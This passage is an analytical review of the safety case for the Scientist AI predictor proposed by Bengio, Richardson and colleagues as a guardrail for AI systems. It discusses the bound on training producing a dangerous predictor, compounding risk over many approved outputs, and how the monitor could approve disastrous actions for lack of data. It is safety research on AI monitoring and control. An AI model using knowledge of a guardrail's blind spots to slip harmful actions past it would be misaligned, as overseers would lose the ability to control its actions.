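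The predictor's accuracy about hypothetical actions depends on requirements that the safety case states but does not prove. One is that the predictor learns to answer interventional questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest training it on statements in the *do* notation and on the results of small staged situations in which a prediction affects the outcome. They acknowledge that their formal model still does not cover such questions. They also assume that one of the predictor's causal models is correct, that the growing dataset eventually reveals everything about the causal structure that observable facts can reveal, and that every future event follows the same mechanism as some past event.

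The predictor could learn from shared mechanisms how rotten wood breaks, but not whether the floor of B is rotten. The data requirement covers only facts that someone might observe, or that follow from such facts, so if nobody ever inspects the corridor, a dataset can meet the requirement without showing whether the floor is rotten. More computing power would bring the predictor closer to the posterior, but even a perfect predictor with the robot's log would put the risk in B at 1.9 per cent whether the floor was sound or rotten.

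The safety case also relies on the predictor's estimates converging to the posterior on the kinds of question that come up in use. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that the predictor may still be overconfident about rare questions, much as an established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach new conditions. Questions about extreme actions are likely to be rare.

### What the safety case leaves open

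The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose approved outputs would together raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar scores on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is one in a billion and training can multiply it by a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

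The argument that only a small share of predictors would allow serious harm is that such harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues stress that this number is illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share could be far larger, perhaps close to one in 100 if a single false belief about the early signs of a crisis caused all 10,000 errors.

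The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm and does not settle whether the posterior "adequately recognizes the relevant hazards". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole sequence of decisions. That assumption needs a separate check because small risks add up. If each of 100 approved outputs raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added together, a risk of 0.1 per cent would become 13 per cent.

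The safety case does not cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data, which is the usual source of error in predictions about untaken actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, acknowledges this limit. It also quotes the organisation's research director, Iulian Serban, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". A predictor without hidden goals would be valuable for that purpose, but it could still approve a disastrous action because its data contained no evidence of the danger.

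The critical note on the Bayesian bound predates this safety case, but its objection that the true theory may be missing from the class of theories considered applies here too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend the assumption that the true theory is included by arguing that language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. This makes the assumption more plausible, but does not ensure that the true theory has much weight. The class also contains all the theories in which an untried action is harmful, as well as those in which it is harmless.

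*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post about an earlier version of the proposal, raises a different objection. It argues that a system cannot work out what causes what from data alone, without making causal assumptions or taking actions, so a predictor that never experiments will fall behind systems that do. One commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that assuming causes come first would not help much, and that a system relying on people's descriptions would only index existing knowledge.

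The data for Scientist AI would include experimental results, so the predictor could learn from actions other people have taken. This weakens the objection for anything people have already tested, such as a common drug or a standard type of floor. For an action nobody has tried, the predictor would have to rely on its prior and on mechanisms it learned from other cases.
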